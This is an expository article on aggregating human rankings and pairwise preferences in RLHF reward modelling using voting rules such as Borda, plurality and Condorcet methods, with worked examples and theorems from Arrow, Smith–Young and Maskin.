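# Learning from human rankings and pairwise preferences with voting rules

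## Rankings, pairwise choices and the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision, usually in elections. It applies to RLHF whenever people disagree about an answer. Each answer gets a single score, so training has to combine conflicting opinions into one, and any procedure that does this is a voting rule, whether or not anyone intended it as one.

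Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can fully describe what makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that people are much better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at defining it.

### From judgments to pairs

An annotator is the person who judges, a prompt is the request, and a response is a candidate answer. In the simplest setup, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common variations. Many teams also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, but the team trained the reward model only on which response won. Other datasets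 contain a separate rating from 1 to 5 for each response, and their makers then build pairs by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

Annotators can also rank several responses at once. Developers often split such a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses becomes six records of which response ranked higher. Each record only compares two responses, so the higher-ranked one may be the less bad of two wrong answers.

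A *profile* is the full list of the annotators' rankings. Here is a small one, with five annotators and three responses to the same prompt:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |

Suppose the prompt asks how to pick a lock. Response A explains the technique clearly, B declines to help, and C explains the technique clumsily. Three annotators think declining is right, two think it is useless, and all five agree that A explains better than C.

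The *pairwise share* P(a over b) is the fraction of annotators who prefer response a to response b. Five rankings of three responses give fifteen pairwise records, which come to this:

| Pair | Votes | Pairwise share |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3–2 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 3–2 | 0.6 |
| A over C | 5–0 | 1.0 |

The share in the other direction is the remainder, so P(A over B) is 0.4. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only these shares as input.

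### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a function r, fitted to human judgments, that gives each response to a prompt a number. In practice it is a neural network, typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single value. Fitting it to comparisons takes an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

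$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(b)-r(a)\right)}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators choose each one half the time. They choose the better response 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

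Training then searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which is the same as minimizing the logistic loss

$$L(r) = \sum \log\left(1+\exp\left(r(b)-r(a)\right)\right)$$

with one term for every record in which an annotator preferred a to b. A term costs 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, 0.69 when the two are level, and 3.05 when the *loser* leads by 3. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive.

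The lock-picking profile shows what happens when the assumption fails. To predict a share of 0.6 for B over A, B's reward must exceed A's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The share of 0.6 for B over C demands the same lead over C. A and C must then have equal rewards, and the model predicts that annotators split evenly between them, when in fact all five preferred A. No set of rewards reproduces all three shares. The minimum of the loss is a compromise, and which response comes out on top depends on the loss function as well as on the annotators. (With enough freedom in r, the compromise orders responses by their Borda score, an eighteenth-century way of counting votes.)

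### Training the language model against the reward

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, π: for each prompt it gives a probability distribution over responses. The last step looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint can end up exploiting its errors. As Lambert writes the formula, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in the same place, so their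 large β means a *weaker* penalty, which is an easy thing to trip over when reading both.

With no other constraints, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose a dataset contains only A and B, with the same 3–2 split, so that B's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than A's. The odds of B against A then rise by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. A narrow majority among the annotators can become near-certainty in the model's behavior, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can grow large in the policy.

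OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, on roughly 10,000 examples for a first round of instruction tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Later methods use fewer steps. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies a loss directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*).

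### Where human preferences stand in 2026

Training on human preferences is now one of several stages. Much of the reinforcement learning in current recipes uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a math or coding problem. If every prompt allows such a check, developers may skip the reward model, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Open-ended tasks can also use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges one by one before a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) also notes a heavy reliance on language models as graders wherever no program can check the answer.

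Human comparisons are still used to train language models. After training on verifiable rewards, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) went through a separate RLHF stage to make it better at following instructions and better to interact with. The reward model has changed more than the data has. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which *generative* reward models, which reason in text before they score, generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones. NVIDIA trained its own on two collections of human preferences plus some synthetic safety data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model of this kind analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and then ranks them. It does this for every pair of responses the policy samples for a prompt, and a further step combines the results into rewards.

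With a pairwise reward model, aggregation happens twice, once when the model learns from people who disagree and again when its pairwise judgments become rewards. Theorems about the Bradley–Terry loss don't automatically cover either step, and they don't describe every system now in use, but the problem they address, how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, remains.

Teams with less money often collect no judgments. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe runs its RLHF stage against an open reward model that others had already trained, and a team that does this inherits the way that training handled disagreement. Outsiders can say little about the leading commercial models because, according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in them is unknown.

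### Noise or different values

Annotators often disagree. Naru News' glossary entry *What is a reward model in AI?* reports that in OpenAI's InstructGPT work, two raters judging the same pair made the same choice only about 73% of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on why the raters disagreed.

Perhaps one response really is better and annotators see this imperfectly, because they hurry or misread. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume exactly this: a true reward function exists, and human choices reflect it up to noise. Annotators are then interchangeable, fitting a reward is ordinary statistical estimation, and more data brings the estimate closer to the truth. (Under particular assumptions about the noise, particular voting rules turn out to be the best estimators.)

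Alternatively, the annotators may want different things. The three who prefer a refusal to a lock-picking lesson rank the two explanations just as the other two annotators do, so they haven't misjudged the lesson's quality. Asking a thousand more people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Fitting one score to such data means making a collective choice, and Conitzer and colleagues call the way reward learning implicitly does this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

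The agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 84% of people hold one view and 16% hold the opposite view. Two people drawn at random again agree with probability 0.73. With one judgment per person on each pair, the two populations produce the same data.

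Real data surely contain some of both, along with biases that annotators share, which fit neither interpretation. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, a preference for flattery and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, adds fatigue and habit as reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference. Shared errors don't cancel out over many annotators as independent ones do, so the noise interpretation is too optimistic even on questions that have a right answer.

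This reading is still sensible for many tasks. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods have worked well where evaluators largely agree. When evaluators' values differ, the choice of voting rule can determine the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting rules each elect a different winner.

### How reward learning differs from an election

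Voting theory needs some adjustment before it applies. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a prompt has unlimited possible responses, of which annotators see only a few. Voting theory also often assumes that each voter ranks every candidate, but an annotator compares only a handful of pairs, and only a small share of the annotators sees any given response. A realistic dataset for the lock-picking prompt might hold five records instead of fifteen, one from each annotator, and might not include A and C, the only pair on which all the annotators agree.

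Reward models also differ from elections in their output, since an election only needs a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the annotators did their work. According to Halpern and colleagues, it must generalize to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. The last of these gets less attention than it deserves. Developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and nothing guarantees that these workers resemble the people the model will affect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on citizens' assemblies, which studies how to select a small group that represents a large one.

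In 2024, Dai and Fleisig divided learning from human preferences into two problems, generalizing from the judgments collected and combining judgments that conflict, and argued that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on the first. In response, they restated the classical properties of voting rules to cover scores, unseen responses and unseen voters. Unanimity, for example, then applies to responses that no annotator has judged. If everyone in the population would prefer one such response to another by some margin, its score should be higher by that margin. Other properties no longer apply, such as a guarantee against ties, which matters when one candidate must take office but has no clear meaning for a function that assigns scores.

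Users interact with the policy trained on the reward model, not with the reward model itself. Halpern and colleagues caution that the policy may lack desirable aggregation properties even if the reward has all of them.

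## Positional scoring rules and their properties

The simplest way to turn a profile into one number per response is to give points for each place in a ranking and add them up. A *positional scoring rule* does this with a fixed list of points, the score vector w = (w₁, w₂, …, w_m) for m responses. An annotator's favorite gets w₁ points, the next response gets w₂, and so on down to w_m. The points never increase on the way down, and first place is worth more than last. The total for a response x is

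$$S(x)=\sum_{i} w_{\mathrm{pos}_i(x)}$$

where the sum runs over the annotators and pos_i(x) is the place that annotator i gives to x. The response with the highest total wins, and sorting by total ranks all of them.

### Choosing the points

Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other place. Veto gives one point for every place except the last. Between these two, k-approval gives one point to each of an annotator's top k responses. The Borda rule uses equal steps (m−1, m−2, …, 0), so a response gets one point for every response an annotator ranks below it. Dowdall's rule gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

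Jean-Charles de Borda published his rule in 1781, but according to Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), it already appears in the fifteenth-century writings of Nicholas of Cusa. Sports organizers adjust the points for each position quite freely. For example, Grossi notes that Formula One awarded 10 points for a win and 6 for second place from 1991 to 2002, then raised second place to 8.

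Multiplying all the points by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the result. If the points w for each place become αw + β, with α > 0, then a response's total S from n annotators becomes αS + nβ, so the order of the totals stays the same. *The socially acceptable scoring rule* (Mahajne and Volij, 2017) uses this to set first place to 1 and last place to 0. With three responses, only the value s of second place is then left to choose. For example, Dowdall's points 1, 1/2, 1/3 become 1, 1/4, 0 after subtracting 1/3 and multiplying by 3/2.

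Adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the choice probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts nor the trained policy. Doubling every reward does change the probabilities, and it changes the policy unless β doubles too. The points from a positional scoring rule determine the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards.

In the lock-picking profile, two annotators rank A, C, B and three rank B, A, C. With points (1, s, 0) the totals are 2 + 3s for A, 3 for B and 2s for C. A therefore wins exactly when s exceeds 1/3:

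| Rule | Value of s | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Dowdall | 1/4 | 2.75 | 3 | 0.5 | B |
| Borda | 1/2 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Veto | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A |

With the usual Borda points (2, 1, 0), the totals are 7, 6 and 2. Each response takes part in ten comparisons, so dividing the totals by ten gives the average pairwise shares: 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

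So the same five people's rankings can make either a refusal or a clear lesson in lock-picking the winner, depending on how many points a second place earns. Their rankings don't determine that number, though data can help to choose the points if the annotators are all estimating one true ranking. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) cites a comparison by McCune and McCune of several methods on real American elections with ranked ballots. Most pairs of methods nearly always agreed on the winner. The lowest agreement, about 76%, was between plurality and a variant of Borda. Elections with one or two dominant candidates may be easier cases than a set of responses sampled from one model, so I would not apply that figure to AI training.

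### What every positional rule satisfies

All of these rules share a group of properties, most of which follow from the fact that they add up points.

*Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on who submitted which ranking. A developer who gives medical experts extra weight on medical prompts deliberately gives up anonymity. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all responses alike, so if two responses swap places in every ranking, they swap places in the result. A rule that breaks ties in favor of refusals isn't neutral. When two annotators rank two responses in opposite orders, no rule can pick a single winner and be both anonymous and neutral.

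Under a *monotonic* rule, a winning response still wins after an annotator moves it up their ranking. Some well-known methods are not monotonic. Grossi describes 25 voters who elect c in a run-off between the two candidates with the most first places. When two of the voters move c up their ballots, c faces a different opponent in the run-off and loses 13–12. Positional rules are monotonic because a response that moves up gains points or keeps the ones it had, and the responses it passes gain nothing.

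Positional scoring rules satisfy *participation*, which means that an annotator never gets a worse result by taking part. Suppose a is winning and a new annotator prefers a to b. The new ranking adds at least as many points to a as to b, so b can't overtake a. Annotators may still gain by misreporting their rankings.

A voting rule satisfies *reinforcement* if, whenever two separate groups of annotators would elect the same response, the combined group elects it too. Where ties are possible, the combined group must elect exactly the responses that both groups elected, if there are any. Positional scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because a response's total score in the combined data is the sum of its totals in the two groups. For example, if a developer buys rankings of the same responses from two firms and A has the highest total in each set, A also has the highest total in the combined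 data.

Positional rules also nearly satisfy *Pareto optimality*. If every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets at least as many points as b from each of them, so b can't finish ahead. But a and b can tie if the rule gives adjacent ranks equal points. For example, if all five annotators rank A first, B second and C third, plurality gives both B and C zero points. Borda and Dowdall avoid such ties because they give each rank fewer points than the one above it.

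### Why reinforcement leads to points

Reinforcement is a restrictive requirement. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any rule for choosing winners that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity must be a scoring rule (cited in Mahajne and Volij). John Smith had obtained a closely related result for rankings in 1973, and the two results together are often called the Smith–Young theorem.

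Continuity here means that if a group of annotators elects only a, then enough copies of that group must still elect a after a few other annotators join. This excludes rules with a built-in second stage, such as Borda with plurality as the tie-breaker. If a wins only on the tie-breaker, one extra annotator who prefers b to a can give b the higher Borda score, however many copies of the original group there are.

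The proof has a geometric core. Anonymity allows a profile to be written as a list of counts, one for each possible ranking, which is a point in a space with m! dimensions. Merging two groups adds their points. By reinforcement, the profiles where a wins are closed under addition, so they form a convex region, and so do the profiles where b wins. A flat boundary can separate two convex regions, and a flat boundary is a linear equation in the counts, in which each ranking contributes a fixed amount for or against a. Neutrality then forces that amount to depend only on the places a and b occupy. Those amounts are the points. (The theorem by itself would allow more points for last place than for first, so one further condition has to exclude that.)

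A reward model has to order responses as well as pick a winner, and for orderings the result needs another condition. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that Kemeny's rule, which returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators, also satisfies reinforcement for rankings. Positional rules differ from it by a property Lederer calls agenda consistency: if some responses are dropped from consideration but the annotators' full rankings are kept, the order of the remaining responses doesn't change. Any method that gives each response one fixed number, as a reward model does, has this property automatically. This is a fairly good case for positional rules, because someone who wants a fixed number per response and also wants merged datasets to preserve any ranking they agree on has few other options.

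### Majorities can lose

However, no positional scoring rule always follows the majority principle of electing the *Condorcet winner* when one exists. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response, taken one at a time. Not every profile has one, but where one exists it looks like the natural choice.

Two profiles with seven annotators each are enough to prove this for three responses:

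| Profile | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First | 3 × abc, 2 × bca, 1 × bac, 1 × cab |
| Second | 3 × abc, 2 × cba, 2 × bca |

In the first profile, a beats both b and c by 4–3, so a is the Condorcet winner. Candidates a and b each have three first places, but b has three second places and a has only two. With points (1, s, 0), a therefore gets 3 + 2s and b gets 3 + 3s, so b finishes ahead of a whenever s > 0.

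The remaining case is plurality, where s is 0 and the first profile produces only a tie. In the second profile, b beats a by 4–3 and c by 5–2, but a has three first places and b only two, so plurality elects a. *Condorcet consistent scoring rules and single-peakedness* (Berga, Correa-Lopera and Moreno, 2019) cites a proof by Peter Fishburn that extends the failure to any number of responses above three.

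By the Smith–Young theorem, only scoring rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity and reinforcement together. Every scoring rule sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner, so no anonymous, neutral and continuous rule can both satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Methods that count majority contests do not satisfy reinforcement.

Positional rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner even when annotators' preferences follow a simple pattern. Berga and colleagues studied *single-peaked* preferences, where the responses lie on a line (from terse to long-winded, say) and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from a favorite point, in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, such preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. But with more than five annotators and three or more responses, no positional rule always includes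 that winner among the responses it elects.

With exactly five annotators and three responses, only one positional scoring rule always places the Condorcet winner first or tied for first. It gives second place a score of s = 1/3. Higher values fail on the lock-picking profile, where preferences are single-peaked on the line C, A, B and B is the Condorcet winner, but A overtakes B once s exceeds 1/3. Lower values fail when two annotators rank the responses abc, one bca and two cba. The Condorcet winner b then scores 1 + 4s and c scores 2 + s, so c outscores b when s is below 1/3. At s = 1/3, the Condorcet winner ties for first in both profiles. The rule is of limited use because it depends on having five annotators and on accepting ties.

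### What Borda protects and what it gives up

Borda can fail to elect a response that most annotators rank first. Three of the five annotators rank B first, but Borda elects A. This can happen with much larger majorities. Suppose a share p of the annotators rank x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. With m responses, x scores one point more than y in each of the first group's rankings, and y scores m − 1 points more than x in each of the others. So y wins whenever (1 − p)(m − 1) > p, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/m. This threshold is two thirds for three responses and 90% for ten.

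Whether this is a defect depends on what last place means. If last place indicates real harm, it is sensible to elect a response that 89% rank second and 11% rank first. If it only means that nine other acceptable answers were a little better, a small minority has overridden almost everyone for no good reason.

Borda never elects a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses its majority contest against every other response. A response's Borda total is the number of votes it receives over all its pairwise contests. With n voters and m responses, a Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its total is below the average of n(m − 1)/2, and some other response must score higher. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner always scores above average, so Borda never ranks it last.

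No other positional rule offers the first of these guarantees for every number of annotators. The second profile above already shows plurality failing. Response a loses to b and to c, both by 4–3, and plurality elects it. With three responses, rules fail in opposite ways on the two sides of Borda's s = 1/2:

- When second place is worth less than half of first, a divisive response can win. Let 10 annotators rank abc, 10 acb, 11 bca and 11 cba. Response a loses both contests by 22–20. It scores 20 against 11 + 21s for each rival, so it wins for any s below 0.43.
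- When second place is worth more than half, a bland response can win. Let 10 annotators rank bac, 10 cab, one bca and one cba. Now a loses both contests by 12–10, but it scores 20s against 11 + s for each rival and wins for any s above 0.58.

Larger groups of the same shape bring both thresholds arbitrarily close to 1/2. For reward learning, perhaps the most useful thing to know about the choice of points is that steep points favor responses that some people love and others hate, flat points favor responses that nobody minds, and only equal steps between ranks rule out electing a response that loses a majority vote against every alternative.

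### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, Kenneth Arrow set out three conditions for a rule that turns any profile into one collective ranking. Two of them are weak. The rule must satisfy Pareto optimality, and no person may be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. The third, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the collective order of a and b to depend only on how each person orders a and b, not on where anyone places c. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three conditions when there are three or more alternatives.

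Grossi's proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for every x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y. Pareto optimality implies that the group of all people is decisive. With the help of independence, one can show that either a given group or everyone outside it is decisive, but not both.

The main step is to show that the overlap of two decisive groups is also decisive. Suppose groups G and H are decisive but their overlap is not. Then the people outside the overlap are decisive. Let the people in both groups rank xyz, those only in H yzx, those only in G zxy, and everyone else zyx. All of G prefers x to y, all of H prefers y to z, and everyone outside the overlap prefers z to x. The collective ranking would have to put x above y, y above z and z above x, which is impossible.

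Now suppose no single person is decisive. Then for each person, the group of everybody else is decisive. Intersecting these groups one after another leaves a decisive group with nobody in it, which is impossible. So somebody is decisive alone, and that person is a dictator.

Positional rules have no dictator, so it must be independence that they violate. A profile from Lederer's paper shows how badly. Start with three annotators who rank abc, two who rank bca and two who rank cab. Borda gives a 8 points, b 7 and c 6. Then add a response d that every annotator places directly below c:

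| Responses ranked | a | b | c | d | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8 | 7 | 6 | – | a, b, c |
| a, b, c, d | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 | c, b, a, d |

The order of the original three is now reversed, even though nobody has changed how they rank them and everyone thinks d is worse than c. A developer who samples one more response per prompt could cause such a reversal by accident, and near-duplicate responses make it more likely.

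### Borda under a weaker independence condition

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts the usual justification for Arrow's condition, that it prevents spoilers, but argues that a weaker condition would also prevent them.

Maskin's example of a spoiler uses names from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved him from first to last, Kasich would win. Independence forbids this change of winner, because no voter has changed their order of Trump and Kasich.

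Independence also forbids using a third option's position to decide between two others, though Maskin considers this reasonable. The lock-picking profile has the same form as his illustration. Suppose the two annotators who rank A, C, B switch to A, B, C. They still prefer A to B, but B's Borda total rises from 6 to 8 while A's stays at 7, so B now wins. Borda violates independence here, yet C isn't a spoiler, since nobody ranks it first. C's position is informative because an annotator who places even the clumsy explanation between the clear one and the refusal probably feels more strongly about the difference between those two than an annotator who doesn't.

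Maskin considers an observer who knows nothing in advance about responses A, B and C, so that every way of assigning an annotator's three levels of satisfaction to them is equally likely. The gap between A and B is the full distance from the highest level to the lowest if C is ranked between them, and only part of that distance otherwise. On average, then, the gap is larger when another response is ranked between the two.

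The *modified* condition requires the collective order of a and b to stay the same between two profiles if each person orders a and b the same way and places the same number of alternatives between them in both profiles. Plurality still violates this condition, because no voter ranked Rubio between Kasich and Trump. Run-off methods violate it for similar reasons.

Maskin then proves that, when every profile is allowed, only the Borda rule satisfies the modified condition together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity, positive responsiveness and a much weaker relative of reinforcement. Positive responsiveness means roughly that extra support for a over b never hurts a against b and breaks a tie in its favor. The weaker relative of reinforcement requires that if several groups have the same complete, strict collective ranking, their shared favorite also wins when they merge. Run-off voting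 and many majority-based methods meet that requirement too, so it is mainly the modified independence condition that singles out Borda.

The main idea of the proof appears in a small case where a third of the annotators rank xyz, a third rank zxy and a third rank yzx. If the rule put x above y, neutrality and anonymity would require it to put y above z and z above x as well, which is a cycle. The same argument rules out y above x, so x and y must tie. The first two groups rank x one place above y, and the third ranks y two places above x. Under the modified condition, only the shares of annotators with these two placements matter, so x and y tie whenever two thirds rank x one place above y and the rest rank y two places above x. If the first share is any larger, x wins by positive responsiveness. This is exactly Borda's comparison, in which one two-place lead cancels two one-place leads.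 The full proof builds every other Borda tie from symmetrical cases like this one.

The same arithmetic applies to the lock-picking profile. Two annotators rank A two places above B and three rank B one place above A, so A wins by four to three. None of Maskin's conditions explicitly involves comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but the rule they lead to makes such comparisons all the time.

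Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters to ensure that exact ties exist somewhere. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025), Barokas and Nitzan extend the result to finitely many voters, such as a group of five annotators. They replace continuity with the condition that a small change in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the outcome too much.

On average, before anyone has looked at the alternatives, a wider gap between two places in a ranking suggests a stronger preference. But with AI responses, the number of places between A and B depends partly on what the model happened to generate. If the responses in between are near-copies of each other, a wide gap is weak evidence that the annotator strongly prefers one to the other. Maskin's theorem is a good reason to prefer Borda to other positional rules when only rankings are available, but a less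 persuasive reason to treat the gaps as measurements of preference strength.

### Socially acceptable responses

Another way to judge a rule is by how much opposition its winners face. Mahajne and Volij call an alternative *socially acceptable* if at least as many people rank it in the top half as in the bottom half, with an exact middle place counting as neither. In the lock-picking profile, A and B are acceptable, but C is not because three annotators rank it last and none rank it first.

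Mahajne and Volij prove that exactly one positional rule always elects acceptable alternatives, meaning those that at least as many voters rank in the top half as in the bottom half. The rule gives +1 for each place in the top half, −1 for each place in the bottom half and 0 for an exact middle. These points sum to zero in every ranking, so the alternatives' average total is zero and the winner's total can't be negative, which makes the winner acceptable. For any other points, they construct a profile in which an unacceptable alternative wins.

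A response is acceptable if at least as many annotators place it in the top half of their rankings as in the bottom half. A rule that gives +1 point for the top half, 0 for an exact middle place and −1 for the bottom half always selects an acceptable response. With three responses this rule is equivalent to Borda. With four it is equivalent to 2-approval, and Borda can select an unacceptable response. Suppose five annotators submit the rankings abcd, adcb, bcad, cdab and dbac. Borda gives a 9 points and each of the others 7, although three of the five annotators place a in the bottom half. This example doesn't clearly count against Borda, because a also beats every other response 3–2, so requiring acceptability would mean rejecting the Condorcet winner.

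*Social acceptability of scoring rules under asymmetric thresholds* (Diss, Larabi and Tchantcho, October 2026) generalizes social acceptability by replacing the top and bottom halves of each ranking with adjustable cutoffs. An alternative is p/q-acceptable if at least as many people rank it in their top p places as in their bottom q, where neither p nor q exceeds half the number of alternatives. For each p and q, the paper determines which positional rules always elect a p/q-acceptable alternative. Such a rule exists if and only if p is at least q, and it is unique when p equals q.

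If p were smaller than q, no rule could always elect an acceptable response. In a profile that contains every possible ranking once, each response would appear in the top p places less often than in the bottom q, so none would be acceptable. When p equals q, the zero-sum argument works again with +1 for the top p places, −1 for the bottom q and 0 in between. When p is larger than q, the test is more lenient and several rules may pass. For example, Borda with four responses passes for p = 2 and q = 1, because a response that more annotators put last than in their top two always has a below-average Borda total and so cannot win.

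These cutoffs could be useful to a developer who cares more about avoiding responses that many people reject than about finding the most popular one. Choosing p and q means deciding how much rejection to tolerate, which is easier to explain to outsiders than a list of points.

### The rules compared

The table applies to three or more responses and any number of annotators. The k-approval column leaves out plurality and veto, so it applies only to four or more responses.

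| Property | Plurality | k-approval | Veto | Dowdall | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity and participation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto optimality | Ties possible | Ties possible | Ties possible | Yes | Yes |
| Always elects a majority's first choice | Yes | No | No | No | No |
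| Always elects the Condorcet winner | No | No | No | No | No |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arrow's independence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Maskin's modified independence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Always elects a socially acceptable response | No | Only if k = m/2 | No | No | Only if m = 3 |

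## Condorcet methods: scoring by majority contests

A *Condorcet method* is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. On the lock-picking profile it therefore elects B, while Borda elects A. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority decisions in 1785. Condorcet methods differ mainly in what they do when no response beats all the others.

### The table of majority contests

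Condorcet methods start from a table of the pairwise votes. Each cell counts the annotators who rank the row's response above the column's:

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 5 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | – |

B has a majority of the five annotators in both cells of its row, so B is the Condorcet winner. The *margin* of a contest is the difference between the two opposite cells, which is 1 for B against A and 5 for A against C. The *majority relation* records only who wins each contest: B over A, B over C, and A over C. The row sums are the Borda totals, and A has the highest total only because of its five votes against C.

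Kenneth May's 1952 theorem is a good argument for letting the majority decide between two responses. It shows that, with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule that always picks a single winner. Grossi's notes contain a short proof. Suppose a rule picks B when three annotators prefer A and two prefer B. Because the rule treats all annotators alike and both responses alike, it must pick A when three prefer B and two prefer A. But if one of A's three supporters switches to B, monotonicity requires that B still win, which is a contradiction. With three or more responses, the majority contests can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

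### How a cycle arises

Suppose three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2–1 and with a different pair of annotators in the majority. This is a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Because the three responses are symmetric in this profile, any anonymous and neutral rule must produce a three-way tie.

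Most cycles are less symmetrical. If four annotators rank ABC, three rank BCA and two rank CAB, then B beats C by 7–2, A beats B by 6–3, and C beats A by only 5–4. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, but overruling the narrowest one gives the order A, B, C.

### Copeland, maximin, Kemeny and ranked pairs

A response's *Copeland* score is the number of other responses it beats by majority, usually plus half a point for each tie. On the lock-picking profile, B scores 2, A scores 1 and C scores 0, so the order is B, A, C. In a three-way cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three tie, even when one majority is much narrower than the others.

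*Maximin*, also known as minimax, scores a response by its worst contest. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) defines the score as the smallest number of voters who prefer the response to any one rival. B gets 3, A gets 2 and C gets 0. In the nine-annotator cycle, A gets 4, B gets 3 and C gets 2. A wins because its only defeat is the narrowest.

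Because maximin looks only at each response's worst contest, it can elect the Condorcet loser, which Borda never does. Suppose nine annotators compare four responses. Three each rank the first three responses abc, bca and cab, while four of the nine place d first and the other five place it last. Then a, b and c each beat d by 5–4, but each gets only three votes in one of its other contests, so maximin elects d.

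*Kemeny's rule* scores whole rankings instead of single responses. For each possible order, it counts the pairwise votes that agree with it, and it returns the order with the highest count. The fifteen votes of the lock-picking profile give:

| Order | BAC | ABC | ACB | BCA | CBA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that agree | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Kemeny returns B, A, C. Borda's order A, B, C comes second, one vote behind, because the two orders differ only on A against B, where the vote is 3–2. The five votes for A over C help A against B under Borda, but under Kemeny they only help put A above C.

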